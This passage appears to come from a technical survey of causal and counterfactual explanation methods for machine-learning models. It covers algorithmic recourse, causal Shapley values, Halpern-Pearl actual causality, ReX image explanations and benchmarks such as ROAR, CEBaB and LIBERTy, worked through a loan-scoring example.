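The counterfactual that held savings fixed required an income of 55, although 50 is enough if savings rise with income. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) therefore search for the set of interventions that changes the decision with the least effort, rather than for the nearest input with a different output. In their example, an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank would need a salary of $100,000 if the balance stayed fixed, but $85,000 is enough if people save 30% of their salary.

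Ignoring the link made that advice too demanding, but it can also make advice fail. A farming team might be advised to move its rice paddy to higher ground to increase the yield, but higher ground is also colder, which could cancel the benefit. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing the recommended features produces exactly the predicted input only if those features do not affect any others. In the loan example, "savings of 7" meets this condition but "income of 55" doesn't, so an applicant who reached that income would score 82.5 instead of 75.

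Someone still has to define what counts as the smallest action. In raw amounts, adding 3,000 to savings is a smaller change than adding 10,000 to income. If each change is divided by the typical deviation of that input (10,000 for income and 1,000 for savings), the raise is smaller, with a size of 1 compared with 3 for the extra savings.

Karimi and colleagues predict what an action would do for one person with a structural counterfactual, which takes three steps. Suppose another applicant also earns 40 but has savings of only 3, and that savings equal income ÷ 10 plus an outside factor.

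1. **Abduction:** work out the outside factor from the person's data. Here it is 3 − 4 = −1.
2. **Action:** replace the equation for the chosen feature with its new value, such as income = 50.
3. **Prediction:** recompute everything else with the same outside factor. Savings become 5 − 1 = 4, the score becomes 50 + 20 = 70, and the bank still refuses.

This applicant needs an income of about 53.3, although 50 would be enough for someone with typical savings.

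Causal recourse does not guarantee a better outcome in the real world. Topping up savings with borrowed money would still count as valid recourse, because the causal model ends at the bank's decision. König and colleagues' improvement-focused recourse adds the real outcome, in this case repayment, to the causal model and looks for actions that improve it. That makes gaming less likely, but the explainer then also has to know what causes repayment.

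### When the causal model is wrong

The bank's records do not show why income and savings move together. Causal Shapley values for the same refusal depend on which reason the user assumes:

| Assumed reason | Income's attribution | Savings' attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Income affects savings | −12.5 | −2.5 |
| Savings affect income | −5 | −10 |
| Family wealth determines both | −10 | −5 |
| Each affects the other | −7.5 | −7.5 |

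All four assumptions fit the records, but they lead to different conclusions about which feature mattered more. Heskes and colleagues prove that causal Shapley values equal independent Shapley values when hidden common causes account for every correlation, and equal conditional Shapley values when the features all influence one another. Anyone who reads either the independent or the conditional values as a description of the real world is therefore also making a causal assumption, perhaps without realising it.

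*shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, reduces the amount a user has to specify by accepting a partial causal order, which ranks groups of features but not the features within a group. For causal Shapley values, the user must also say whether hidden common causes affect the features within each group. The package cannot check whether this information is correct.

A wrong graph can also make recourse advice fail. If family wealth determines both features, the bank would refuse our original applicant again after a raise to 50. The simpler advice to reach 55 would have worked under either graph. Ignoring the link is the cautious choice here because a raise never reduces savings, but the rice example shows that it isn't always.

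Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that, even with the right causal graph, no amount or type of data can in general guarantee recourse without the true equations when an action affects other features. Suppose savings are one tenth of income plus or minus 1, with equal probability. In one world, people who save less than average for their income keep doing so after a raise. In another, low savers become high savers, and high savers become low savers, once their income passes 45. An experiment that gave random people raises would produce the same distribution of savings in both worlds, but after a raise to 50, the applicant with savings of 3 would score 70 in the first world and 80 in the second.

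One solution is to recommend actions that have a high probability of success. One version assumes that outside factors add normally distributed noise, averages over many possible equations, and adds a safety margin. The other makes no assumptions about the equations and uses the average effect of the action on similar people. On synthetic and partly synthetic loan data, methods that relied on a single estimated model often recommended actions that failed or required larger changes than necessary. Both versions still assume that the causal graph is correct, so these results do not show how well they work when the graph is wrong.

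### Does causal attribution survive retraining?

Three formulas fitted the bank's records equally well but had different attributions. The table gives income's attribution followed by savings' for each method, assuming that income causes savings:

| Formula | Independent | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric, income first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income + 5 × savings | −10, −5 | −7.5, −7.5 | −12.5, −2.5 | −15, 0 |
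| 1.5 × income | −15, 0 | −7.5, −7.5 | −15, 0 | −15, 0 |
| 15 × savings | 0, −15 | −7.5, −7.5 | −7.5, −7.5 | −15, 0 |

Conditional and asymmetric values are the same for every formula because they depend only on the model's scores for people like those in the records, and the formulas all give those people the same scores. Causal values vary because setting savings alone creates combinations unlike those in the records, and the formulas score these combinations differently. Causal values still vary less than the independent values and never rank savings above income.

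Real retrained models rarely agree this closely. Caraker and colleagues report that their impossibility theorem still applies to conditional SHAP when correlated features have equal causal effects. This is plausible because two features that deserve the same score will be nearly tied, so small differences between models can reverse their order.

The asymmetric values are stable here because the user's causal order assigns all the credit to income in advance. Savings would still get a score of 0 if the bank used 15 × savings, where savings are the only input. With the order reversed, savings would get −15 under every formula, including the one that doesn't use savings.

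## How can one identify the actual causes of a single prediction?

An applicant who asks why a bank refused their application is asking about actual causality, which concerns particular events, such as whether David's 30 years of smoking caused the cancer he got last year. General causality concerns patterns, such as smoking causing lung cancer. A pattern may not explain a particular case. For example, flu shots lower people's risk of flu in general, but Alice's shot neither caused nor prevented her illness. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) draws this distinction and gives a formal test for actual causes.

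### Where the simplest test fails

Lawyers often use a "but-for" test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Counterfactual explanations, such as "with savings of 7 the bank would have approved", rely on the same idea.

The test fails in cases of overdetermination, where two causes occur together and either would have been enough. Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match. The forest would still have burned if only one of these had happened, so the test implies that neither caused the fire.

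It also fails in cases of preemption, where one cause acts first and cuts off another. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it first, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter, even though it would have shattered without her. Yaacov and colleagues give a medical example, in which a patient dies of an allergic reaction to a blood transfusion that would otherwise have killed them by raising their potassium level.

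### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 that handles both cases. In Halpern's modified version, a set of facts X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts in X and the outcome all really occurred.
2. There is a set of other variables W, possibly empty, such that changing the facts in X while holding W at its actual values would have prevented the outcome.
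3. X contains nothing unnecessary, so no smaller part of X meets the second condition.

W is the contingency set. If it is empty, the second condition is the but-for test applied to X as a whole.

The degree of responsibility turns the verdict into a number for each fact:

responsibility = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

Here |X| and |W| are the numbers of variables in the two sets. If a fact belongs to several causes, we use the cause and contingency set with the smallest |X| + |W|. A fact that belongs to no cause has a responsibility of 0.

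Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of x₁ and x₂ is 1, and both are 1. Changing x₁ to 0 leaves the output at 1, whether or not we hold x₂ fixed, and the same is true of x₂. Changing both gives 0. The cause is therefore the pair {x₁, x₂} with an empty W, and each input has a responsibility of 1/(2 + 0) = 1/2. If the model output 1 only when both inputs were 1, changing either would change the output, so each would be a cause by itself with a responsibility of 1.

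Responsibility falls further when more facts have to change. If a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, at least 8 supporters would have to switch sides to change the result. Any 8 of the 17 supporters form a cause, and each supporter has a responsibility of 1/8.

Older versions of the definition also allowed W to take values it did not actually have. We could then set x₂ to 0, so that x₁ decides the output, and each input would be a cause by itself. This freedom led to some strange results. Suppose A loads B's gun, B never fires it, and C shoots a prisoner with another gun. The 2001 version counts A's loading of the gun as a cause of the death, because we may imagine that B fired and C did not. A 2005 update fixed this case but left other problem cases. Halpern's modification removes many of the remaining ones by holding W at its actual values.

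### What the contingency set does

To capture the order of events in the rock-throwing case, we need variables for whose rock hits the bottle. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's has not already hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

| Situation | Suzy's rock hits | Billy's rock hits | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | yes | no | shatters |
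| Suzy does not throw | no | yes | shatters |
| Suzy does not throw, and we hold "Billy's rock hits" at "no" | no | no | stays intact |
| Billy does not throw | yes | no | shatters |

The third row shows that Suzy's throw is a cause. W contains one variable, "Billy's rock hits", and holding it at its actual value removes the backup that would otherwise hide the effect of her throw. Her responsibility is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock hits whatever he does, for any choice of W. The pair of throws is not a cause either, because Suzy's throw alone meets the second condition.

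The same reasoning can expose discrimination that a counterfactual explanation would miss. In an example from *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022), Billy rejects every religious job applicant, Cindy rejects every applicant who isn't religious, and an applicant must get past both. A religious applicant would still have been rejected if they weren't religious, so changing their religion does not change the decision. But if we hold fixed the fact that Cindy did not reject this applicant, changing their religion gets them the job, so their religion was a cause of the rejection.

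### Verdicts that depend on the variables and the definition

If the rock-throwing model omits the two variables that record whose rock hits, it has the same structure as the model that needs only x₁ or x₂. The two throws together are then the cause, and Billy is as responsible as Suzy.

Adding a variable to that model can also change which inputs count as causes. Suppose we add a variable B, which is 1 when x₂ is 1 and x₁ is 0, and otherwise 0. The model "output 1 if x₁ or B is 1" gives the same output as the original for every input. When x₁ and x₂ are both 1, B is 0. If we hold B at 0 and change x₁ to 0, the output becomes 0, so x₁ is now a cause by itself. But x₂ is no longer part of any cause, and its responsibility falls from 1/2 to 0.

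Halpern works through this example with the forest fire and considers the result an advantage, since the choice of variables expresses which details we care about. This is reasonable for a fire, but a lender could use the same freedom to choose which input is named as the cause. Taking the variables from the actual steps of the lender's program would limit that freedom, but it requires access to the model's internals.

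Different definitions can also identify different causes from the same variables. Suppose company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only A is a cause. Under the older ones, B is also a cause if A could have dumped an intermediate amount, such as 50. The definitions can differ in the same way for a score with a threshold, like the bank's.

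In some cases, every version gives an answer that seems wrong. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If we hold the poison fixed, the person would have died without the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. Yet if the bodyguard had not added the antidote, there would have been no poison. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) had already called an earlier version's handling of such cases a "serious defect" and proposed adding information about what normally happens. We can then disregard contingencies that are less normal than the real events. To apply this to a prediction model, someone would have to decide which inputs are normal.

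Beckers instead starts from sets of facts that guarantee an outcome. A fact is an actual cause if it belongs to a minimal set of this kind and the set would no longer guarantee the outcome if the fact had some other value. In the model where either x₁ or x₂ is enough, each input is a cause by itself, as in the older versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition.

Beckers also argues that explanations should state which variables people must leave alone. In the bank's causal model, an income of 50 guarantees approval because it raises savings to 5. An applicant told only that "an income of 50 is enough" might spend some of those savings and be refused. A sufficient explanation in Beckers's sense would add that the applicant must let income determine savings. A counterfactual explanation needs the same warning and must also name any variables that have to be held fixed. Beckers proves that every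 counterfactual explanation contains an actual cause, and that every actual cause is part of a sufficient explanation.

Most explanation tools assume that the inputs do not affect one another. Beckers proves that, under this assumption, the different kinds of sufficiency are equivalent, as are the different kinds of counterfactual dependence.

### Finding causes in images

The assumption that input features do not affect one another is easiest to defend for images, since covering one pixel does not change another. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) therefore treats a classifier as a causal model with two layers, in which outside factors set the pixels and the pixels determine the label.

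A causal model with only inputs and an output cannot represent preemption inside the classifier. Suppose a lender's software refuses any application that fails a fraud check, without scoring it. If a flagged application would also have scored too low, the fraud check preempted the score. An explainer with access only to the inputs and the decision would treat this as overdetermination.

Exact causes are also hard to compute. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single fact is a cause is NP-complete, so with every known method the search can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Independent inputs make the problem easier, but finding exact explanations for images is still impractical.

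ReX, a tool that Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, describe, therefore searches for an approximate answer. It defines an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the original label when everything else is masked. The steps are:

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles and run the classifier with different combinations of them masked.
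2. Give each rectangle a responsibility. If the label needs two rectangles, for example, each gets 1/2.
3. Divide the most responsible rectangles again, keeping visible any others that the label needs, until the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels.
4. Repeat from 20 random starting divisions and average the results into a ranking of pixels.
5. Starting from a fully masked image, reveal pixels in order of rank until the classifier gives the original label.

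The final set is always sufficient for the label, but it may not be minimal.

ReX defines a pixel's "sufficient responsibility" as 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it. In the model that needs only x₁ or x₂, either input is enough when the other is masked, so each has a sufficient responsibility of 1, although its responsibility for the original prediction was 1/2. In the model that needs both inputs, each has a sufficient responsibility of 1/2 and a responsibility of 1 for the original prediction. Chockler and colleagues prove that their explanations match actual causes in the fully masked image, where the facts to explain are the masking and the missing label. ReX therefore finds what is enough to produce a label, which may not be what would have to change to remove it.

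Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with up to eight other tools on three classifiers and four sets of images. They used ReX's final step to extract a sufficient set of pixels from every tool's ranking. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the average set covered these percentages of the image:

| Tool | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3 | 2.9 | 16.9 |
| Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal layers | 4.9 | 3.4 | 62.8 |
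| LIME | 6.5 | 4.9 | 22.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 40.6 | 34.1 | 47.1 |
| Kernel SHAP | 66.9 | 43.6 | 54.8 |

ReX found the smallest sets, but it is the only one of these tools designed to find them. Another test used photographs with added black patches that did not change the label. On ResNet50, 97% of ReX's explanation lay outside the patches, compared with 85% to 92% for the other tools. ReX took about six seconds per image, including the final step.

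The results were less consistent on two common measures of a pixel ranking. Insertion reveals pixels in order of rank and measures how quickly the classifier becomes confident. ReX did best on ResNet50, but LIME did better on ViT. Deletion removes pixels in the same order, and confidence fell much faster with several gradient methods than with ReX. Chockler and colleagues reject deletion as a measure of quality because an image can contain several sufficient sets of pixels, and the label can stay the same until all of them are damaged. One photograph of a starfish had four such sets. This is a fair defence of ReX, but someone who wants to know what would change the label needs the information that deletion provides.

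### Necessity and sufficiency scores

Insertion roughly tests whether a feature is sufficient for the output, and deletion roughly tests whether it is necessary. Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, use these two ideas to connect different kinds of explanation. A feature's necessity score is how often changing it alone would change the output. Its sufficiency score is how often the output would stay the same if we kept the feature fixed and varied everything else. They argue that counterfactual methods search for necessary features, whereas LIME and SHAP mainly measure sufficiency.

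In one of their examples, a model outputs 1 if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, and both inputs are 1. Lowering x₁ to 0.88 changes the output, but so does lowering x₂ to 0.49. If each input is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the scores are:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Sufficiency | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Shapley value | 0.68 | 0.29 |

The Shapley values reflect both sufficiency and necessity, so it is only partly right to call SHAP a measure of sufficiency. With neither input known, the average output is 0.03. If x₁ is revealed first, the average rises to 0.50, which is the sufficiency score of x₁. If x₁ is revealed last, the average rises from 0.11 to 1, and that increase of 0.89 is its necessity score.

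Mothilal and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on three datasets about income and credit, using 200 predictions from each. To measure necessity, they let a counterfactual search change only one of the three top-ranked features. On the German credit data, none of these features scored above 50% for necessity, and many scored below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three almost always changed the prediction. To measure sufficiency, they fixed one top feature and let the search change the rest. On two of the datasets, fixing the feature made counterfactuals no harder to find, so the sufficiency scores were close to 0.

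Both are strict tests of attribution. The German data have 20 features, so the necessity test compared a single feature with 17 others acting together. The sufficiency test searched for exceptions, so a feature that preserved the output in 90% of random trials could still score 0 if the search found cases from the other 10%. Still, the results show that a top-ranked feature often cannot decide the outcome by itself. Higher-ranked features were generally more necessary than lower-ranked ones, as a user would hope.

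The methods also differed on which features mattered. On the German data, the features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th were the two that the counterfactual method DiCE changed most often, in 98% of cases. On a hospital model with over 200 features, DiCE gave most importance to triage measurements, LIME to the patient's main complaint, and SHAP to demographic features.

Chockler and Halpern object that Mothilal and colleagues' formal definition has too strong a necessity condition. Suppose a candidate needs only one of three votes to win and receives all three. One vote should be enough to explain the result, but under that definition only the three votes together explain it. Similarly, a cat's ears and nose might be enough for the label "cat", and so might its tail and hind paws. Most image explainers would return one of these sets.

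The scores also depend on which inputs count as possible. Tumours are rare, so almost any pixel appears sufficient for the label "no tumour" if we average over the whole population. Chockler and Halpern recommend averaging over scans of patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and requiring scores very close to 1. A good explanation would then have to cover all the places where a tumour was likely.

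Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, score sets of features instead of single ones, and they define necessity differently. For a factor c and an outcome y, the scores are:

- **Sufficiency:** P(y | c), the share of cases with the factor that have the outcome.
- **Necessity:** P(c | y), the share of cases with the outcome that have the factor.

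Under these definitions, a counterfactual explanation gives a change that is sufficient for the other outcome. "Savings of 7 would have been enough for approval" and "savings of 4 were necessary for the refusal" can describe the same fact about the bank's model, so the link between counterfactuals and necessity depends partly on wording.

LENS lists the smallest sets of features whose sufficiency exceeds a chosen threshold, then calculates how many cases with the outcome these sets cover together. In one test, a language model wrongly rated the text "read book forget movie" as positive. LENS identified "read", "forget" and "movie" as jointly sufficient for this rating, and replacing any one of them with "plate" changed the rating to negative.

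On credit and spam data, LENS's best set of features was more sufficient than SHAP's top features at every set size from one to nine. This shows that SHAP's top features are often not the most sufficient set, but it is not independent evidence that LENS is better, because LENS chose its sets by searching for high sufficiency. The search has to consider every combination of features, so Watson and colleagues kept it manageable for emails by dividing them into about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) combines sufficiency and necessity in a single problem.

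### Scores that follow causes between features

Varying each feature separately ignores effects such as that of income on savings. LEWIS, a system that Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021) present in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, calculates both scores with interventions, so other features can change in response. It asks different questions about approved and refused applicants:

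- **Necessity:** among approved people with the actual value, how likely is it that a different value would have led to refusal?
- **Sufficiency:** among refused people with the actual value, how likely is it that a different value would have led to approval?

In one example, an applicant called Irrfan got a loan, and his credit history has a necessity score of 53%, meaning that with a worse history he would have had a 53% chance of being refused. In another, Maeve was refused, and the purpose of her loan has a sufficiency score of 28%, meaning that she would have had a 28% chance of approval if she had wanted the money for furniture. Each statement gives a fact, a foil, a change and a probability, so it combines a contrastive explanation with a causal one.

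These probabilities describe people who share the features the user conditions on. Suppose again that half of the bank's applicants save 1 more than a tenth of their income and half save 1 less, and that they keep these habits after a raise from 40 to 50. The raise would work for everyone in the first half and nobody in the second. Its sufficiency score of 50% would mislead any applicant who took it as their own chance of success.

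LEWIS needs a causal diagram but not the full equations. Galhotra and colleagues give conditions under which historical data determine the scores, or at least limit them to a range. As with causal recourse, a wrong diagram can still make the results wrong.

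## Which explanations are most accurate when the right answer is known?

We need to know how a model behaves to score an explanation of it for accuracy, but people usually want explanations because they don't know that. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues call this a paradox in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026).

Even when a model is fully transparent, the right answer can depend on what is held fixed. In the loan example, the applicant's low income lowers the score by 10 points if savings stay fixed and by 15 if savings follow income. Independent Shapley values match the first figure, asymmetric ones match the second, and causal ones fall halfway between. The test's designer chooses which figure counts as correct, and that choice helps determine which method appears most accurate.

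Counterfactuals are easier to check, since running the model once on the changed input is enough to see whether the output changes. Checking that no smaller change would have worked is much harder, because it means searching every input closer to the original.

### Removing features and measuring the change

Chockler and colleagues evaluated ReX with deletion and insertion tests, two common ways to score a ranking of features. If the top-ranked features matter, the model's output should change quickly in both tests.

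Both tests depend on the choice of baseline. If we replace the loan applicant's values with averages, removing income changes the score by 10 and removing savings changes it by 5, so a ranking with income first does better. If we instead use the values of an applicant with an income of 50 and savings of 8, removing income still changes the score by 10, but removing savings changes it by 20, so a ranking with savings first does better.

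Removing features also creates unfamiliar inputs. When a classifier becomes less confident about a photograph with black patches, the cause may be the missing evidence or the patches themselves. Cai and colleagues also cite 2024 work showing that one can search directly for the removal order that changes the output most, which gets an excellent score without being designed to explain anything. Deletion and insertion tests can show that a group of highly ranked features affects the output under a particular kind of removal, but not that each feature's score is right.

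In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It removes the top-ranked features from every example in the dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on altered inputs, it is no longer tested on a kind of input it has never seen. Hooker and colleagues reported that many popular attribution methods did no better than random rankings.

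However, ROAR measures what the data contain, which can differ from what the original model used. Suppose the bank's formula is 15 × savings. A correct attribution gives savings all the credit, so ROAR deletes savings and retrains. Because income is always ten times savings in the records, the new model can predict just as well from income, which makes the correct attribution appear worthless.

Cai and colleagues identify another problem with negative scores. A feature that counts against the predicted class ranks last, so it stays in the image, but it may still show part of the object. A retrained model can then learn to recognise the object from such features. In their experiments on three image datasets, three gradient-based methods all did worse than random under ROAR when 90% of the features were removed.

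One suggested test keeps the top-ranked features instead of removing them and checks whether accuracy stays high. This wouldn't settle the loan case either, since a model retrained on income alone would be as accurate as one retrained on savings alone. A stricter version freezes the original network and retrains only its final layer. If the frozen layers respond only to savings, keeping only income leaves the final layer with nothing useful. Training only this layer, on a tenth of the data and for a tenth of the training time, is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

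Cai and colleagues then compared how accurate the model stayed when they kept the top-ranked features and when they removed them. A larger gap suggests a better ranking:

| Model and images | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR10 photographs | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet photographs | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
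| SwinT, ImageNet photographs | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

The first three rows are weaker evidence for Integrated Gradients than they look. Cai and colleagues had theoretical reasons to expect it to rank first, and they treated its consistent first place as a sign that their test worked. They also filled in removed features with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses.

The failure on SwinT, an image transformer, was unexpected and therefore more informative. One possible cause is cancellation. For the model (x₁ − x₂)², with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of zero because the gradient is zero all along the line between the two points. Yet changing either feature alone to 0 would raise the output from 0 to 1. Adding noise to the points on the line reduces this problem, and a version of Integrated Gradients that adds this noise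 scored 30.1 on SwinT.

### Randomising the model

A parameter-randomisation check replaces some or all of a trained network's weights with random numbers and runs the explainer again. The explanation should change because the model has changed. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check in 2018 and found that some methods for explaining image models produced much the same picture for a trained network as for a random one.

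Failing the check is strong evidence against a method, since an explanation that barely depends on the weights cannot describe what the network learned. Passing it proves little about accuracy, because even a faulty program that swapped the scores for income and savings would pass, as its scores would still change whenever the weights of the bank's model changed.

### When does an explanation carry information?

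An explanation can be calculated perfectly and still reveal almost nothing about how the model treats other inputs. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues study what someone can safely conclude from an explanation beyond the prediction itself.

They start from F, the set of all models that the recipient considers possible. The prediction f(x₀) for an input x₀ narrows this to a smaller set, and the explanation may narrow it again:

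- F_predict contains every model in F that gives the same prediction for x₀.
- F_explain contains every model in F_predict for which the same explanation is also valid.

Now draw a random sample S of n other inputs and list all the combinations of outputs that the models in each set could give on S. The explanation is informative for samples of that size if, with probability greater than zero, F_explain allows fewer combinations than F_predict:

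Pr( F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S ) > 0

Suppose the applicant learns that the score is 60 and that its gradient is 1 for income and 5 for savings. If the applicant knows that the model is linear, these facts determine its formula, and an income of 41 with savings of 4 must score 61. But if the model could be any differentiable function, that score could be anything. We could take any such function that scores 60 for this applicant and change it only in a tiny region around the applicant's data to give it the required gradient. Its outputs on the sampled applications would stay the same, so the gradient rules out none of the possible outputs there.

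Günther and colleagues prove similar results for four kinds of explanation. One is the anchor, a rule that covers the input and a region around it where most points get the same label. The anchor's precision is the share of points with that label. For the loan, "income below 45 and savings below 6" is an anchor with a precision of 1, because every such application scores below 75.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
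|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or any polynomial | the gradient is limited in size and in how fast it changes |
| SHAP with independent averages | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function | the tree's depth has a known limit, or the score changes at a limited rate and the explanation includes the counterfactual's score |

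The proof is less obvious for SHAP than for gradients because SHAP uses the model's outputs at inputs far from x₀. However, apart from the overall average output, it uses only outputs at inputs that exactly match x₀ in at least one feature. A deep enough tree can enclose each sampled input in a region small enough to contain no such matches. The tree can then give any outputs on the sample without changing the SHAP values at x₀.

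SHAP can be uninformative even for simple models if some combinations of feature values never occur in the data. Günther and colleagues consider two features that are always equal, which resembles the link between income and savings in the bank's records. Independent averaging also uses the combinations that never occur, so two models can agree on all the real data and have different SHAP values, or have the same SHAP values and disagree on the real data.

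The results apply to counterfactuals as well as attribution. "With savings of 7 the bank would have approved" gives the model's output at one point, and if the model is irregular enough, the output could be a refusal at 7.01. A counterfactual that is provably the closest is informative even for complex models, because every closer input must get the original decision. An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 is informative for a similar reason. But practical search methods rarely guarantee finding the closest counterfactual.

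For the same unrestricted classes, any finite number of explanations is still uninformative if the anchors do not overlap.

"Uninformative" has a narrow meaning here, though. An applicant who can reach exactly the recommended values has learned something valuable, even though a random sample would almost never contain that point. The definition also concerns what the recipient can rule out with certainty. Training does not usually produce arbitrary functions, so a gradient can still be good evidence about a typical network, as it sometimes was in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can help with debugging. They recommend adding information about the model's complexity to the explanation when people need reliable conclusions to make decisions.

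### Restaurant reviews with one thing changed

Another way to test accuracy is to change something a person would recognise, such as the quality of the service in a restaurant review, and measure how the model's output changes. The measured change is the right answer that an explainer has to predict.

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) was the first large benchmark of this kind for language models, built from 2,299 real reviews. Crowdworkers edited the reviews to make the food, service, ambiance or noise level sound good or bad, or to remove any mention of it, while keeping everything else the same. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" could become a review with a friendly waiter. The result was 15,089 texts. For 99% of the edits, a majority of five other workers agreed that the edit had achieved its aim.

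The models under test predict a rating from one to five stars. For each edit, the correct effect is

effect = f(edited review) − f(original review)

where f gives the probability of each rating. The error is the distance between this list of five changes and the list that the explainer predicts. One measure of distance combines direction and size, and two others consider only one of these.

The explainers work with concepts, such as service, instead of single words. The simplest looks for another real review with the desired combination of concepts and uses the model's output for it. S-Learner fits a simple model that predicts the network's output from the concepts. TCAV finds a direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to a concept and measures how sensitive the output is to it. ConceptSHAP gives each concept a Shapley value. INLP removes a concept from the internal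 representation. These are the errors for BERT, an older language model, and lower is better:

| Method | Direction and size | Direction only | Size only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching review | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

No method was clearly better overall than borrowing another review. ConceptSHAP and TCAV predicted the direction of the effect no better than chance.

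The matching method and S-Learner had information about whether an edit made the service better or worse. TCAV and ConceptSHAP did not, so they could hardly predict the direction of the effect. Abraham and colleagues also had to adapt TCAV and ConceptSHAP, since neither was designed to predict the effect of a particular edit. The results therefore show that a user shouldn't read TCAV or ConceptSHAP scores as predictions of that kind, but not that Shapley values are worse than matching in general.

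### Letting a language model write the counterfactual

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, generated a new review instead of using an existing one. They asked ChatGPT to change one concept in the original text and leave related concepts unchanged, then ran the model under test on the result. They also trained a faster method that searches existing reviews for a close match.

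They tested these methods on CEBaB with five models and 24 kinds of change. The table gives the average error when a method used one substitute text and when it averaged the effects from ten:

| Method | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Trained matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
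| Matching on concepts | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generated texts did much better than matches, but the small language model was trained on human edits from the same benchmark. Matching also depends heavily on which reviews are available. When Gat and colleagues added the correct human edits to the collection, the error of their trained matching method fell to 0.09.

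They also proposed a weaker standard, order-faithfulness, which only requires an explainer to rank effects in the right order. If changing the service affects the rating more than changing the noise level does, the explanation should rank service higher. They proved that approximate counterfactuals meet this standard, while methods that use only observed correlations can fail when a hidden cause affects the data. But the proof assumes that the approximate counterfactuals give, on average, the same predictions as a real intervention, which may not be true of a language model's edits.

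### The same methods with a known causal model

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, tested that condition with texts whose causes they controlled. They wrote structural causal models for three tasks: predicting violence against nurses from interviews, diagnosing diseases from forum posts, and rating job applicants from personal statements. Each causal model has at least eight concepts. To make a pair of texts, they:

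1. drew values for all the concepts from the equations and recorded the outside factors;
2. had the language model GPT-4o write a text from those values, an invented author's background and a template;
3. set one concept to a new value and recomputed everything that depends on it, with the same outside factors;
4. had GPT-4o write the text again with the same background and template.

GPT-4o generated the two texts without randomness, so only the changed concepts could make them differ. The right answer is again the difference between the tested model's outputs for the two texts.

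The table shows averages over three tasks and five tested models. The order score is the share of comparisons between effects where the explanation gets the sign right, so random answers would score about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Order score |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
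| Matching on general text similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Counterfactual written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |

On LIBERTy, matching beat generated counterfactuals, the reverse of the result on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that CEBaB partly measured how well a language model imitates human editors, since both make small changes to an existing text. LIBERTy's matches come from the same process as its correct counterfactuals, so they reflect how its concepts vary together.

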